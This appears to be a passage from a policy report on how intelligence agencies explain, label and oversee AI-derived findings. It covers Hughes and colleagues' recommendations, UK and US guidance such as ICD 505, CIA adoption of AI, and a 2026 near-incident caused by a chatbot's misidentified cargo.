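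The officials examined the AI's results much more critically than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and they wanted support from other sources. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes action.

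The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those with more expertise led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. Written estimates before the discussion might have given the less expert officials more say.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Give analysts standard terms for describing AI's limitations, and guidance on when to tell decision-makers that AI was involved.
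2. Keep the final assessment understandable to everyone, and provide technical details on request.
3. Find out what training analysts need and provide it.
4. Teach decision-makers and their staff the basics of AI and how agencies check it.
5. Offer short, optional briefings by experts before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI.
6. Set up a formal programme to accredit AI systems for intelligence work.

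The study also describes how analysts should condense technical information as it moves up the chain. They would first reduce a model's error rates and other measures to its accuracy and historical consistency. They would then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose the probability term and confidence statement in the final report. Participants generally agreed that most final reports need only say that AI contributed, because the analyst remains responsible for considering its limitations. Technical detail might also lead readers to give the AI too much weight.

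This makes reports easier to read, but it discards information that later reviewers need. A very accurate but inconsistent model could get the same rating as a less accurate but consistent one. The rating also describes the model in general, so it can't replace the model's probability for the claim in question. The second recommendation could partly solve this if the technical details available on request included that probability and a record of every change.

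The study measured what made officials comfortable, not whether they made better decisions. The exercise had no comparison group or real outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed. The recommended training is partly meant to build decision-makers' trust in AI-based assessments, but more trust improves decisions only if the assessments are reliable.

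### What British and American agencies have done since

The British government promised to "carefully consider" the findings in *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. In March 2025 it published the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, which require full references in assessments, and its current guidance on explaining uncertainty. That guidance doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't provide the standard terms that Hughes and colleagues wanted.

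The UK Ministry of Defence sets out separate rules on testing and assuring AI in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Such checks may be hard to obtain, since both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them are limited, according to Knack, Shute and Ashurst's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026). The agencies may also have done more than the public can see, since they use AI almost entirely in secret, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*.

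Rules for US intelligence agencies come closer to requiring a record that travels with the data. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies must also keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Staff remain accountable for conclusions based on AI and must be able to reject its findings.

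However, the directive lets agencies omit the notice for security reasons, and the notice only has to disclose that AI was involved, not the model's confidence level. Agencies must audit their AI and test it for unexpected changes in performance, but these requirements don't cover the people who edit its output. Most of the directive doesn't apply to unmodified AI tools that are free to the public. Federal News Network describes a separate standard that partly fills that gap by explaining how analysts should cite generative AI and other open sources.

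CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Defense One (2026). In the Iraq estimate, the key judgments had fewer caveats than the full text. AI could remove such caveats when drafting key judgments, or help preserve them by comparing the judgments with the full text. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency has already used AI to write one report with no human involvement. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency couldn't wait for "a risk-free approach", according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026).

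An incident in spring 2026 shows how much a missing or unnoticed source label can matter. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Their account, quoted further in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), relies on anonymous sources. Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. US Central Command didn't immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

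The directive on AI was already more than a year old. With a prominent note that the identification came from a chatbot, the planners might have known what to check before anyone took off.
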